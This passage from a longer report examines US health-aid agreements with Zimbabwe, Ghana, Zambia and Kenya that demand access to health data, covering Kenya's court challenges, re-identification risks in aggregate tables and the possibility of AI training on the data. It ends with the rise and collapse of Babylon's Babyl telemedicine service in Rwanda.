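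American officials also say that early warning protects both sides. Mich Coker, the US chargé d'affaires in Zambia, called a strong Zambian health system "a first line of defense". The US lost the information it received through the WHO when it left in January 2026, so it now has to get more of it directly from governments. The US created part of this problem itself, but the threat from disease is real, as the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo showed. Outbreak warnings depend on case counts, locations and the pathogen's genetic sequence, and years of patients' treatment histories would add little to them.

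Supporters can also point out that American health programmes have long collected data from the countries they fund, and that PEPFAR published much of it. The senators acknowledged this history in their letter but objected that no earlier programme had required direct access to a country's electronic systems. They also asked whether the department had considered automated exports of ready-made totals, which would meet most auditing needs without a login. Stephanie Psaki, who coordinated global health security under President Joe Biden, told ProPublica that the US would never accept the same terms in reverse.

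Human Rights Watch objects most to audits of compliance with the Helms Amendment, a 1973 law that bars American aid from paying for abortion as a method of family planning. It reports in *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (allAfrica, 2026) that all seven memoranda require broad data access for these audits. A country that refuses access risks its whole package, from $124 million over five years for Liberia to $1.8 billion for Nigeria.

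The law applies only to what American money pays for, but Human Rights Watch fears that officials may restrict abortion more widely to be safe, for example in Mozambique, where it is legal up to 12 weeks. This forecast is reasonable because clinic managers would not know what an auditor with access to their records might count as a violation.

### Zimbabwe: the cost of refusing

Zimbabwe pulled out of talks on a $367 million agreement in February 2026. Nick Mangwana, the government spokesman, said the US wanted the country's biological resources and data over an extended period without guaranteeing access to any resulting vaccines or treatments. He added that the US was not offering its own epidemiological data in return.

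Zimbabwe's information minister, Zhemu Soda, has since given a more alarming account, telling Parliament that the US had wanted private health data for medical research. The US embassy disputed this, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Disputes Zimbabwean Govt's Recent Account On $365 Million Health Deal* (August 2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the draft text. Mangwana's complaint is easier to believe, because the specimen agreements that other African countries signed contain the kind of terms he described.

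American health funding to Zimbabwe stopped at the end of September. *A data-sharing clause derailed US-Zimbabwe health talks* (Mutsaka, 2026) linked the end of funding to the collapse of the negotiations, as did the US ambassador, Pamela Tremont. According to *US ends health programmes in Zimbabwe after government rejects MOU* (ZimLive, 2026), Tremont said that the US respected Zimbabwe's decision and would help with the handover, and that relations would now focus on trade and investment, including in mining and artificial intelligence.

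Zimbabwe therefore kept control of its records and samples but lost the funding behind much of its HIV programme. More than 95% of Zimbabweans with HIV are on treatment, so many patients could be affected if the government cannot replace the money. Any harm will take time to appear in the figures. *Health crisis looms for Zimbabwe following US withdrawal of aid* (Moyo, 2026) reports over 65,000 malaria cases and 174 deaths by mid-April, almost double the figures a year earlier. That rise came before the September cutoff, although earlier American cuts may have contributed to it.

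### Ghana: a refusal that reopened talks

The US offered Ghana $109 million over five years, and Ghana refused in April 2026. *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. It was published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which has an interest in making American aid look bad, but much of the account comes from a named official, Arnold Kavaarpuo, head of Ghana's Data Protection Commission.

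Kavaarpuo said the proposal covered datasets, dashboards, reporting tools, data models and data dictionaries, and that ten US entities could use them without Ghana's prior approval. A data dictionary lists a database's fields and the codes used in them. It contains no patient information, but it shows how the whole system is structured, which would help a foreign company build software for Ghana's hospitals or combine Ghanaian records with those from other countries. Kavaarpuo compared the arrangement to "outsourcing the health data architecture of the country to a foreign body".

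You and colleagues also report that the US wanted 25 years of health records and would have let medicines with American approval enter the market without review by Ghana's regulator. Agence France-Presse reported that the US also wanted a real-time link to the biometric database behind Ghana's national identity card, but this claim is less well supported because it relies on unnamed sources.

President John Dramani Mahama said in September that the cabinet had "thrown out" the proposal "in record time". The US then reopened talks, and on 10 October Mahama said it was willing to change or remove the terms that Ghana disliked (*US engaging Ghana to review rejected health compact agreement*, 2026). Ten days later the health minister, Kwabena Mintah Akandoh, was examining a revised proposal and said he was under no pressure to sign (*Gov't reviews revised US health financing proposal after initial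 rejection*, 2026). Ghana has not yet received the money or signed away any data, and it may still get a better offer.

### Zambia: a deal without the data clauses

Zambia's health talks with the US became tied to copper. In December 2025 the US announced a plan for a large grant package in return for cooperation on mining and business reforms. By February, Zambia's government had said that part of the health proposal did not serve the country's interests. In March The New York Times published a leaked State Department memo that recommended showing a willingness to "publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale". Mike Reid, PEPFAR's chief science officer, resigned in protest. About 1.3 million Zambians were taking HIV medicine at the time.

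The talks stalled in May over the data terms and the US demand for a minerals pact. On 8 October the US and Zambia signed a revised agreement worth $2.49 billion over five years, with $1.52 billion from the US and $975 million from Zambia. Roma Chilengi, the health minister, said the negotiators had "completely removed" the clauses on sharing individual health data and that Zambia would not have to share any specimens.

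Zambian ministers have given different accounts of how closely the deal was tied to minerals. Chilengi said that even the original health draft had not mentioned them. Mulambo Haimbe, the foreign minister, said the government had insisted on separating the two agreements and was still negotiating the one on minerals. Both statements can be true if the US linked the agreements in the talks but not in the health draft. Zambia could still end up trading copper for the health agreement.

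Motsoeneng (2026), in *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute*, judged that Zambia got better terms than its neighbours. It is harder to say whether the delay cost Zambia money. Earlier in the year, some press reports put the American offer at $1 billion and others at up to $2 billion. The final $1.52 billion is between those figures, but less than the US used to spend there.

The US will also pay to expand Zambia's electronic medical records and to make its disease data systems work together. Zambia will probably go on reporting totals from these systems, which would let the US track how its money is spent and watch for outbreaks. If so, the agreement undermines the claim that accountability requires access to individual records. But American officials may simply have decided that minerals mattered more.

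Other countries could not necessarily have matched Zambia's success. Zimbabwe rejected a memorandum with similar terms outright and lost its funding about a week before Zambia signed. Zambia had kept negotiating and had the advantage of copper. Namibia also rejected some clauses, according to local media, and the US announced in September that it would phase out HIV funding there, though neither government has publicly connected the two. Ghana's reopened talks suggest that the State Department has become more flexible since the summer, at least with governments it still wants agreements with.

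### Is the data for training AI?

Some commentators think the US wants African health data to train AI models. African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026) makes this claim most plainly. It links the deals to American competition with China over training data and to Trump's 2025 promise to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI, but quotes no clause, memo or official to support the link.

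AI training is a plausible motive for seeking the data. African Business cites an estimate by GIZ, Germany's development agency, that only 2% of the world's AI training data comes from Africa, so millions of African patient records would be hard to find elsewhere. But the systems listed in the template also suit auditing. Stock and pharmacy systems are useful to an auditor but of little use for training a diagnostic model, while medical records and laboratory results could be used for both.

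American officials say that the data will be aggregated and anonymised. Only aggregation would rule out most medical AI training, because a model can learn from patient files without names but very little from district totals. Kenya's agreement, for example, excludes individual-level data only "to the maximum extent practical".

Under Uganda's agreement, the data is for delivering and auditing health care. A US company that trained a commercial model on it would stretch that purpose, though officials interpreting the agreement could argue that a diagnostic tool helps deliver care. The specimen agreements are broader and explicitly allow American companies to use the material to develop tests and treatments. They do not mention AI, but their wording appears to allow a company to train a model on pathogen genomes to design a test. This concerns data on viruses and bacteria more than patients'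 records.

On 11 August 2026, the eight senators, led by Raphael Warnock, asked Rubio whether the department would share any of the data with US companies for commercial purposes, including training AI models, and whether patients or their governments could object. They also asked whether the US government would object if China attached the same conditions to its aid, since a State Department cable had criticised Chinese data policies a few months earlier. They requested a reply by 31 August, but the department has not published one. Democrats, the senators' party, won control of Congress in November, and the committees they lead could demand the unpublished agreements. *Trump's global health strategy is emerging. What will the Democratic Congress say?* (Emanuel, 2026) examines how the new majority might treat the strategy.

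There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a model on data from these agreements, and perhaps little data has been transferred. Cullinan (2026), in *Despite The Deadline, US Bilateral Health Deals Not Ready For Implementation*, reported on 30 September that the memoranda with 35 countries were due to take effect the next day but were not ready.

If the data did train a model, African patients might benefit. African Business notes that language models have given potentially harmful medical information to Africans and people of African descent because the models lacked relevant data. Alberto Lemma, a researcher at the think tank ODI Global, supports training medical models on local data, but wants African governments to get specific benefits in return, such as access to the AI tools, lower prices, and help building local expertise. Neither ProPublica nor the Associated Press describes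 any published terms that include such a return.

Lemma also argues that African countries would be no worse off than before if they kept their data. That would be true if a company were simply offering to buy it, but when HIV treatment depends on sharing the data, as Zimbabwe found, a country can lose a great deal by refusing. Lemma's other proposal, that African governments should bargain together as oil producers do, would make the threat to withhold treatment harder to carry out, but 21 of them had already signed separate agreements by the time African Business published the idea.

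## Kenya's health agreement with the United States and the ruling that struck it down

Kenya was the first African country to sign an agreement under the America First Global Health Strategy. Kenya's prime cabinet secretary, Musalia Mudavadi, signed it with Marco Rubio in Washington on 4 December 2025, with President William Ruto in attendance. A year later Kenya's High Court declared the deal void.

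The deal consists of a five-year Cooperation Framework, which sets the funding, targets and audits, and a seven-year Data Sharing Agreement. Kenya published both. Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*, an online collection of the texts, includes no other country's signed data agreement, so Kenya's is the best available evidence of what a government has accepted.

### What the money was for

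The yearly figures in the US and Kenyan governments' *Cooperation Framework* (2025) add up to $1.63 billion from the US, including US administrative and audit costs. Annual US funding falls from $414 million in 2026 to $161 million in 2030. Over the same period, Kenya plans to raise its own health spending in steps, by a total of 115 billion shillings, which press reports put at about $850 million. If Kenya falls short, the US plans to cut its funding by the amount of the shortfall.

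The largest item, about $748 million over the five years, is for "strategic interventions", a broad category that covers technical assistance and possible projects ranging from laboratory upgrades and staff training to health insurance and digital health. Medicines, tests, other supplies and frontline workers' pay come to about $349 million, less than a quarter of the total. In 2026 the US planned to spend about $77 million on HIV drugs, tests and related supplies, and to pay 28,668 frontline health workers. Kenya was to put 13,293 workers on its own payroll from 2028.

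Another $175 million, about a tenth of the total, was for data systems, nearly eight times the $22.5 million set aside for surveillance and outbreak response. It would pay for software developers, cloud computing, licences and computers. Much of it would go to TaifaCare, the record system that Kenya had already installed in 1,500 public health facilities and planned to extend to 8,000 by 2028. Kenya would pay any running costs that the US did not specifically cover.

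As with CloudWalk's offer to Zimbabwe, the equipment would help build the database that the United States wanted to see. But TaifaCare belongs to Kenya and clearly helps patients, since doctors can look up test results in it.

### Seven years of data

Under the Data Sharing Agreement, Kenya provides data from "Covered Data Systems". *Kenya’s Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (Munga and Mosero, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes access to surveillance systems, electronic medical records and warehouse platforms. The two governments left the systems and authorised users to be named later. American officials would mostly use dashboards and reporting tools, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *List of Conditions U.S. Must Meet in New Health Deal with Kenya*. Kenya would also supply login credentials "where appropriate", People Daily reports in *Kenya and United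 States sign 7-year data sharing agreement*.

Under the agreement, Kenya shares aggregated data as a rule and undertakes not to provide individual-level or personally identifiable data, but only "to the maximum extent practical". Kenyans.co.ke paraphrased this as a ban on sharing such data unless absolutely necessary, which is much stricter. American officials would then have to show that they need a patient's record, whereas the agreement's wording could allow a record to be shared because an old clinic system cannot easily produce totals.

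Ouma Oluga, the principal secretary for medical services, ruled this out. "It will not be individual data, but aggregate data," he said, according to The Standard's *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal*. That may have been the government's intention, but a later official could still have used the exception in the text.

Individual records could also reach American officials through audits. Kenya intends to provide "any information needed" to check its figures at up to 5% of health facilities. One of the audited figures is the accuracy of the data fields, which is hard to check without looking at individual records. But the auditors see only a sample, and their access must comply with Kenyan law and have the Data Protection Commissioner's agreement.

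The agreement's written terms on ownership and law are favorable to Kenya. Kenya keeps sole ownership of the data and all intellectual property in it, and Kenyan law prevails if it conflicts with American law. The US may use the data only for the Framework's activities and targets, and must report any breach within the time that Kenyan law allows. Anyone publishing research on the data needs Kenyan approval and Kenyan co-authors.

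Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2026), in *Health Data Protection and Governance Under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*, call this ownership without control. Once an American official downloads a table, Kenya cannot reliably tell who combines it with other data or whether it is deleted. Maleche heads KELIN, a Kenyan health rights organisation that pressed for changes to the deal, but the texts of the agreements support the criticism. KELIN's *Joint CSO Advocacy on Kenya USA Health Framework* (2025), written with other groups, points out that the data agreement defines no consequences for breaking its terms. Under the Framework, the governments settle disputes through diplomatic talks.

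*Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026), a JURIST commentary by the legal researcher Shirley Genga, objects that the duties are lopsided because Kenya alone must keep the data accurate and the systems secure. That is true, but the systems belong to Kenya, and giving the US a larger share of the maintenance would also have given its contractors more access to them.

The exit terms are a bigger problem. Either government can leave the Framework with six months' notice, but according to Kenyans.co.ke, ending the data agreement requires both governments' written consent. Kenya's main protection is its right to restrict or stop data sharing if the US cuts its funding. But Kenya acknowledges in the Framework that it must provide the data requested for reporting if the programme is to continue as planned.

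### What the leak changed

On 2 December 2025, two days before the signing, the Kenyan whistleblower Nelson Amenya warned on X that the US would get complete access to the national health database, under American law. Genga writes that the document Amenya posted appeared to be a model specimen-sharing agreement, so it was probably the template the US was offering to many countries rather than a draft Kenya had negotiated.

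The signed terms are clearly better for Kenya than the templates. The data agreement lasts seven years rather than up to 25, and Kenyan law takes precedence. Public Citizen lists no specimen agreement for Kenya, and Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* also reported that Kenya had held back on specimen sharing. The Framework mentions only an intention to continue testing specimens and sharing pathogen data under Kenyan law.

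The public outcry may not have produced these gains, since two days is very little time to renegotiate an agreement. Oluga said that the government had consulted the Data Protection Commissioner before signing, so Kenyan officials may have won the changes earlier. Outsiders cannot tell without an earlier Kenyan draft.

The health minister, Aden Duale, released the data agreement on 8 December, and KELIN and its partners say the government disclosed the texts only after sustained pressure. By then the template had shaped the debate. On 9 December, Vota (2025) still told readers of the technology site ICTworks that Ruto had signed away 25 years of data under US federal law, including personal medical records. Critics who relied on the template were attacking terms that Kenya had not accepted, but they had little other information until the government published the actual terms.

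American officials tried to calm the dispute. Mignon Houston, a State Department spokesperson, said the data belonged to the Kenyan government, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Says Only Epidemiological Data Will Be Shared Amid Privacy Fears* (2025). Susan Burns, who headed the US embassy in Nairobi, told The Standard (*Suspect health deal*) that the two countries already had data agreements and that this one did not involve identifying individuals.

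### How a district total can expose one patient

Whether Burns's assurance holds depends on how the ministry aggregates the data. A live feed can reveal a single patient when a clinic's total rises by one overnight. A monthly table can also reveal a patient, even if the ministry hides the small numbers.

The following invented figures show HIV tests of men aged 50 and over in one district in one month. As a common precaution, the ministry hides the results of any clinic with a number below five.

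| Clinic | Men tested | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Town hospital | 212 | 14 |
| Market health centre | 57 | 6 |
| Village dispensary | hidden | hidden |
| District total | 270 | 21 |

Anyone can recover the hidden numbers by subtraction:

Men tested at the dispensary = 270 − 212 − 57 = 1

Positive results at the dispensary = 21 − 14 − 6 = 1

The only man who took the test there has HIV. His name isn't in the table, but a neighbour who saw an older man go in for a test that month can learn his result from it.

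The ministry could prevent this by hiding the health centre's figures as well. A reader would then learn only that the two clinics together tested 58 men and found 7 positive, but an auditor could no longer check the health centre. The ministry would also have to apply this precaution to everything it releases, because a second table, split by week or by age, might let a reader work out the hidden figures by subtraction.

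A live dashboard is harder to protect than a printed table. Users who can filter by clinic, date, age and sex can subtract one total from another, so the system would have to refuse queries about small groups and also detect when two harmless queries would be revealing together. Adding a small random error to every figure also protects patients, but it makes the data less useful for finding a missing box of drugs.

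The agreement should specify the smallest group that a dashboard may show. KELIN and its partners complained that it did not define the thresholds for identifying people. They also could not tell whether Kenya would aggregate the data before sending it or whether American systems would do so on arrival. If American systems did it, patient-level records would leave Kenya, which would largely defeat the promise to share only totals.

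Kenyan law appears to take the stricter view of what counts as safe. The *Data Protection Act* defines anonymisation as removing identifiers so that the person "is no longer identifiable". By that standard, the table above is not anonymous, although it contains no names.

This affects whether the sharing was legal. Munga and Mosero argue that the Digital Health Act of 2023 requires health data to stay in Kenya, with narrow exceptions such as health tourism, and that routine sharing with a foreign government is not one of them. The obvious counterargument, that district totals are no longer anyone's personal data, is strong for a large hospital's figures but weak for the village dispensary's.

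But some warnings about re-identification go too far. Munga and Mosero cite studies in which researchers linked supposedly anonymous hospital and insurance records to named people. Those files had one record per patient, which made them far easier to trace than totals. Genga warns that AI can re-identify individuals in aggregated data, but no software can identify a patient from a total of 212 without other information about the group. AI would mainly speed up the subtraction by running it across thousands of tables and matching the results with other sources.

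### What the agreement leaves open for AI

The Framework does mention AI, as technology to be installed in Kenya. The two governments plan to support machine-learning tools that help clinicians make decisions, AI for disease surveillance and drug forecasting, and a "data lake", a large store that pools data from many systems for analysis. If these tools work, Kenyan patients would benefit first.

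The agreement has no clause on whether anyone may train a model on the shared data, who would own the model, or what should happen to it when the agreement ends. It also doesn't forbid recipients from trying to re-identify people. A ban would be easy to add and would cover contractors as well as officials.

The data agreement confines the US to the Framework's purposes. Under the Framework, neither government is to give exchanged information to third parties, apart from its support contractors, or use it for other purposes without written consent. But the Framework also states that it creates no legal rights or obligations, so its confidentiality paragraph is more a promise than a binding rule. Munga and Mosero are therefore only partly right that the agreement has no binding limits on secondary use and no clear limits on passing data on, which they write could let Kenyan data end up in the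 datasets used to train commercial models.

The limit on purpose is also less restrictive than it looks, because the Framework's activities include AI for clinical care. An American contractor that trained a diagnostic model for TaifaCare could plausibly argue that it was carrying out the agreement. Whether the contractor could then sell the model elsewhere is unclear. For products the governments develop jointly, the Framework leaves intellectual property to case-by-case decisions, and the data agreement leaves the sharing of other benefits to separate agreements. Munga and Mosero reasonably worry that Kenya would have to negotiate those terms later, when it might urgently need money.

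Genga adds that an AI system can keep what it has learned after it loses access to the data. The agreement has rules for storing and disposing of data, but a model trained in its second year could still exist after the seven-year agreement ends. Kenya's court order against World left the same gap because it did not mention trained models.

How much this matters depends on the exception for individual-level data, because district totals are of little use for training medical AI. If Kenya had shared only totals, an American AI company could have gained little from the agreement. The two governments could have ensured that Kenya shared only totals by deleting the words "to the maximum extent practical".

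### From the first petition to the Court of Appeal

Within a week of the signing, the Consumers Federation of Kenya (COFEK) and Okiya Omtatah, a senator and constitutional activist, filed separate petitions in the High Court. Omtatah argued that the deal breached privacy and health data law and that parliament had not approved Kenya's $850 million share.

On 11 December 2025 Justice Bahati Mwamuye suspended the Framework only "insofar as it provides for" the transfer of medical, epidemiological or sensitive personal health data, according to his order as quoted in The Standard's *Why court has barred US-Kenya Sh207 billion deal*. Support for drugs and salaries under the deal could continue.

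Eight days later, in Omtatah's case, Justice Mwita suspended the whole Framework, according to JURIST's *High Court halts Kenya-US health deal over constitutional concerns*. The order was temporary. KELIN's *High Court Issues Conservatory Orders on Kenya-US Health Cooperation Framework* explains that the court found the petition raised serious questions but did not decide whether the deal was lawful.

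The attorney general, Dorcas Oduor, went to the Court of Appeal in January 2026. COFEK meanwhile tried to withdraw its petition. Justice Patricia Nyaundi refused, holding that courts must keep control of constitutional cases brought in the public interest. Omtatah offered to argue COFEK's case alongside his own. Citizen Digital's *Court declines to withdraw petition challenging Kenya-US health deal* reported that Nyaundi would hear the two cases together on 25 May.

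The Court of Appeal judges announced their decision in two stages, so reports date it to either May or October 2026. They lifted the High Court's orders on 12 May and promised to give their reasons later. In October they gave those reasons and formally set aside the ruling of 19 December, according to allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026).

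The government could therefore carry out the health programme for almost seven months before the final judgment. It is unclear whether any data moved in that time, or whether it could have moved lawfully. The appeal judges' reported orders set aside only the December ruling in Omtatah's case, so Mwamuye's narrower ban on data transfers, made in COFEK's case, may have remained in force.

### Treatment against control of data

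Both sides told the judges they faced irreversible harm. COFEK argued that once medical data went abroad, no Kenyan court or regulator could recall it or oversee its use. The government argued that blocking the agreement threatened programmes serving about 1.4 million Kenyans, and that interrupted HIV and tuberculosis treatment could lead to drug resistance.

The three appeal judges sided with the government for the time being. They said some patients might die without the programme, "an irreversible consequence". They also worried that the US might spend the money elsewhere before the appeal was over. Katiba Institute, which had also taken World to court, replied that expediency in health care was no reason to set aside constitutional safeguards. Opponents added that the government had already increased its own funding to cover possible shortfalls.

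If judges have to choose between a patient's treatment and a district's statistics, they should choose the treatment. Mwamuye's order avoided that choice by blocking the data and leaving the drugs alone, so it was the better order, provided that the US would go on paying without the data. Mwita's wider order followed too quickly for anyone to find out whether it would. Zambia's agreement of October 2026, which leaves out the clauses on individual health data, suggests that the US might have accepted a compromise.

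The danger to patients was also less immediate in December than in May. The Framework refers to existing American projects that were due to run until 31 March 2026, so Mwita's order did not by itself cut off their supplies. The risk was greater after March because the US had been buying about $75 million of medicines, tests and mosquito nets a year, compared with Kenya's $106 million. Kenya might have been able to replace the American money, but probably not within a few weeks.

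Control of data also matters to patients themselves. Maleche and colleagues argue that people who fear that officials will use their records against them may avoid HIV or tuberculosis tests. They give no figures for Kenya, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, this is a reason to doubt that weak data protection is simply what patients must accept in return for better treatment, especially in groups that the police or their neighbours already target.

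### The judgment of 8 December 2026

Nyaundi declared both the Framework and the Data Sharing Agreement void with immediate effect. According to KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), she found that the process leading to them had breached Article 10 of the constitution, which requires public participation, transparency and accountability.

The judge based the ruling on how the government made the deal. KELIN says the court struck down both texts for lack of public participation. ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026) and Channel Africa's *Kenyan court declares $1.6 bln US health pact unconstitutional* report separately that the data agreement violated the constitution, but none of these reports mentions a ruling that the data clauses themselves breached the right to privacy. The judgment therefore seems to leave open whether seven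 years of access to Kenyan health data would have been lawful if the government had consulted people first.

The attorney general and the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner asked Nyaundi to suspend the ruling for 30 days to allow diplomatic and legislative consultations, and she refused. Maleche and colleagues want the commissioner to play a central part in approving such agreements, but according to Oluga, the commissioner had cleared this one before the office asked for the suspension.

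No appeal was reported on the day of the judgment, though the government may still bring one. When the appeal judges let the Framework proceed in October, they stressed that no court had yet declared it unconstitutional. That reason no longer applies, but the danger to patients remains, so the government can repeat its argument about treatment if it asks the Court of Appeal to suspend the judgment.

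### May a government sign first and consult later?

The Framework describes itself as "not an international agreement". A government could cite this wording to argue that it had made no commitment and so did not need to consult the public. Nyaundi accepted that the deal was not a treaty but called it a binding bilateral agreement, and held that "the executive cannot commit the people of Kenya" without meaningful public participation.

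Her view fits the deal's practical effects. The deal would have required Kenya to hire thousands of workers, spend billions of shillings and open its data systems, and Kenya would have lost money if it fell short. If a disclaimer were enough to avoid consultation, governments could add one to any controversial deal.

Supporters of the government can fairly reply that diplomacy requires some secrecy and speed. The US had dismantled its old aid agency, Kenya needed a replacement quickly, and a long consultation could have left patients without drugs. Few governments could function if every agreement with a donor needed a national debate. This is a good argument for a short consultation, or for signing an emergency agreement on medicines first. It is a weaker defence of the data clauses, because Kenya could have bought medicines in 2026 without deciding who would see its dashboards in 2032.

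The lawyer Peter Wena told The Standard that individual Kenyans "cannot realistically consent" to a deal that governments negotiate without public input. Omtatah went further, saying that health data belongs to each individual, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Omtatah Breaks Silence After Court Ruled on His Petition*. If he is right, even public hearings would not be enough, because a majority cannot give away one patient's data. Kenyan law, however, treats health data as a national strategic asset, which implies that the state may decide whether to share it.

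For district totals, a public process seems a reasonable compromise. Asking every patient to approve a count of malaria cases would be pointless, and the count would be useless if a tenth of the patients were missing. The case for asking each person is much stronger for individual records. Even for totals, participants in a general hearing could ignore the people most at risk, since most Kenyans do not have HIV and gain little from a rule that hides small numbers. KELIN and its partners therefore asked the government to involve patients' groups in designing the reporting systems and to publish drafts while there was still time to change them.

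Semafor's *Kenya pushes back as US eyes more African health deals* predicted that governments elsewhere, particularly those with weaker data protection laws, were unlikely to face much resistance. Since then, the governments of Zimbabwe, Ghana and Zambia have themselves objected to American data terms. Kenya's government defended the terms, and citizens had to go to court, where they won on the ground that they had a right to be consulted. If the government now holds hearings and signs the same clauses again, a judge may have to decide whether the clauses themselves are lawful.

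## Rwanda's agreements with Babylon, OpenAI and Anthropic

Rwanda has signed several agreements with foreign technology companies, but the public has mostly seen announcements, not contracts. Kenyans, by contrast, could argue about their government's health agreement because they could read it. Rwanda's first partner was Babylon Health, a London company that offered medical consultations by phone. The most recent are OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude.

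### A doctor by phone

Babylon launched its Rwandan service, Babyl, in 2016. A patient dialled a short code on any mobile phone to book an appointment, and a nurse or doctor called back. Prescriptions and laboratory orders arrived by text message as codes, which the patient took to a clinic or pharmacy. This suited a country where smartphone penetration was 15%, according to Babylon (2020).

By January 2018 Babyl was serving 750,000 people. In March 2020 the government signed a ten-year agreement to extend the service nationwide. The company then had over 2 million registered users and had carried out more than a million consultations, according to the Rwanda Development Board's *Government of Rwanda, Babyl partner to provide digital healthcare to all Rwandans* (2020). Public health insurance covered the service, and patients could pay their share by mobile money.

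*Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026), a study of Babyl based on interviews and focus groups with 192 people, reports that only about half of the 2 million patients enrolled by August 2020 had used the service to seek care. Later estimates of registrations range from 2.4 million to 2.8 million, in a country of about 13 million.

Under the 2020 agreement, the Development Board also expected Babyl to compile electronic medical records for "a large proportion of the Rwandan population", which would make referrals easier. MobiHealthNews' *Babylon looks to expand health services to Rwandans without cellphones* explains that patients registered with their national identity numbers. The company could therefore have linked each person's consultations over many years into data fit for training. But in its announcement, the board did not say who would own the records, whether Babylon could train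 on them, or what would happen to them if the agreement ended early.

### What Babylon hoped to gain

Babylon's executives talked more about investors than about data. Mobasher Butt, a Babylon doctor, told an alumni event in June 2021 that "a big part of our story" was showing investors that the model could work everywhere, including in emerging markets (INSEAD's *Harnessing AI for Healthcare in Rwanda*). Shivon Byamukama, who ran Babyl, had praised Rwanda at the 2020 signing for "acting as a proof of concept country". The national contract was useful to Babylon as advertising, even if no patient records left Rwanda.

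Babylon may also have wanted the records. Innovations in Healthcare's *Babylon Innovator Profile* describes the company's machine-learning research as drawing on large volumes of medical data and "continual learning from our own users". That description covers the whole company, which also had patients in Britain, so it makes training on Rwandan records plausible but doesn't show that it happened.

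Babyl's records would also have had demographic gaps, because the service did not treat children or chronic diseases such as diabetes. All 12 participants over 50 in *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* needed help from a Babyl agent to register, and 5 of the 12 health centres in the study had no agent. The researchers chose participants to cover different kinds of user, so these figures do not describe the country as a whole, but they suggest that a model trained on Babyl's consultations would have learned mostly from younger and better-educated adults with short-term illnesses.

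### Adapting the symptom checker

By May 2019 Babylon had tried its AI with more than 10,000 patients in Rwanda but had not yet translated it into Kinyarwanda, the national language, according to Rwanda Today's *UK firm to use artificial intelligence in healthcare provision* (2019). Best Practice AI's *Babylon Health claims 82% accuracy for video medical diagnosis* reports secondhand that a Rwandan health minister told the BBC the app asked no questions about malaria, and that Babylon disputed this.

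Malaria is a good example of why a symptom checker needs adapting. In its simplest form, the checker starts with how common a disease is among similar patients, then adjusts for what the patient reports:

odds of the disease after the answers = odds before × how many times more common those answers are in people who have it

Suppose chills are four times as common in feverish patients with malaria as in other feverish patients. If 1 feverish patient in 1,000 has malaria, as might be true in a British city, a feverish patient with chills has about a 0.4% chance of having it. If 300 in 1,000 have it, the chance is about 63%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a symptom checker that could safely ignore malaria in London would be dangerous in a Rwandan district where the disease is common.

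A developer can adapt a symptom checker to local diseases without access to patients' files, because the starting odds can come from a health ministry's aggregated case counts. Individual records help with the multiplier, because the developer can compare what patients reported with what they turned out to have. Babyl's records would have been useful for this mainly when a patient later took a test.

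Babylon said it had adapted its AI to Rwanda's language, disease patterns, treatment pathways and culture, but the descriptions on its website and in the press don't specify the data it used. The company announced the finished tool in December 2021. Nurses in Babyl's call centre used it to choose their questions, and it passed their notes to the doctor if the patient needed a follow-up (Digital Health's *Babylon launches AI-powered triage tool in Rwanda* (2021)).

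It is unclear whether the tool made triage more accurate. INSEAD's summary of the June 2021 event credits AI with shorter consultations and better care, but gives no figures. The event took place six months before Babylon announced the launch, so the claim could at best have been based on a pilot.

### The parent company fails

Rwandans lost Babyl because of events in London and the United States. Babylon had lost $221 million in 2022. On 7 August 2023 its rescue deal with a creditor collapsed. The next day Centene, an American insurer that accounted for about 48% of Babylon's US business, cancelled nearly all its contracts with Babylon, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy*.

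Rwanda's health minister, Sabin Nsanzimana, met Byamukama on 7 August to draw up a contingency plan. Byamukama said Babyl was still open and looking for investors so that it could run as a separate company or with a partner (The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023)). Babyl employed more than 600 people. A former employee told allAfrica that Babyl stopped work around 7 September, with more than six years of the ten-year agreement left.

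The ministry advised patients to go to their nearest health facility. Nsanzimana later said that the effect had been minimal because Babyl had expanded in small phases and patients had other options. He called it "a great initiative but not able to sustain itself" (Kagina, in *Health Minister Nsanzimana on AI, exit of Babyl, cutting foreign trips*). "Small phases" does not fit a service that reached 450 of the country's 510 primary health facilities, but he was probably right that most patients could get care elsewhere. They did lose the convenience of a call that spared them travelling, queuing or losing a day's pay, and some women had valued being able to ask about reproductive health in private.

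*Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* reports that the service halted "for system redesign" and that problems such as poor integration with clinics contributed to its closure. Babylon's bankruptcy is a much better explanation of why the service stopped in September 2023. The researchers finished their interviews in January 2023, seven months before Babylon collapsed, and did not study its finances. Some of them also work for Rwanda's social security board, which insured most of Babyl's users, or for Irembo, a Kigali company now involved in the country's telemedicine.

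According to the study, clinic staff could not see Babyl's consultation records. One health worker said, "We don't know what the doctor prescribed or why patients were referred." When Babyl closed, the clinics therefore had no shared history to use in continuing those patients' care.

Neither the government nor Babylon appears to have said publicly who took custody of the records, though patients who had registered with their national identity numbers deserved to know. Some of the data survived, and researchers in Rwanda have since analysed about 3.9 million Babyl consultations with identifying details removed. There is no sign that a creditor sold the records, whereas 54gene's lenders tried to sell its biobank in Nigeria.

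Rwanda has since relied more on local organisations. The health ministry has built its own patient-record platform, e-Buzima, to replace paper files in public facilities (The New Times' *Rwanda launches AI-powered mobile apps to improve health services*). In November 2025 the Gates Foundation, which had also funded Babyl, committed $4.07 million over three years to Irembo for the national telemedicine service (Gates Foundation's *Irembo Limited* (2025)). Former Babyl team members are developing symptom checkers and other AI services under the name TelemedicineABC.

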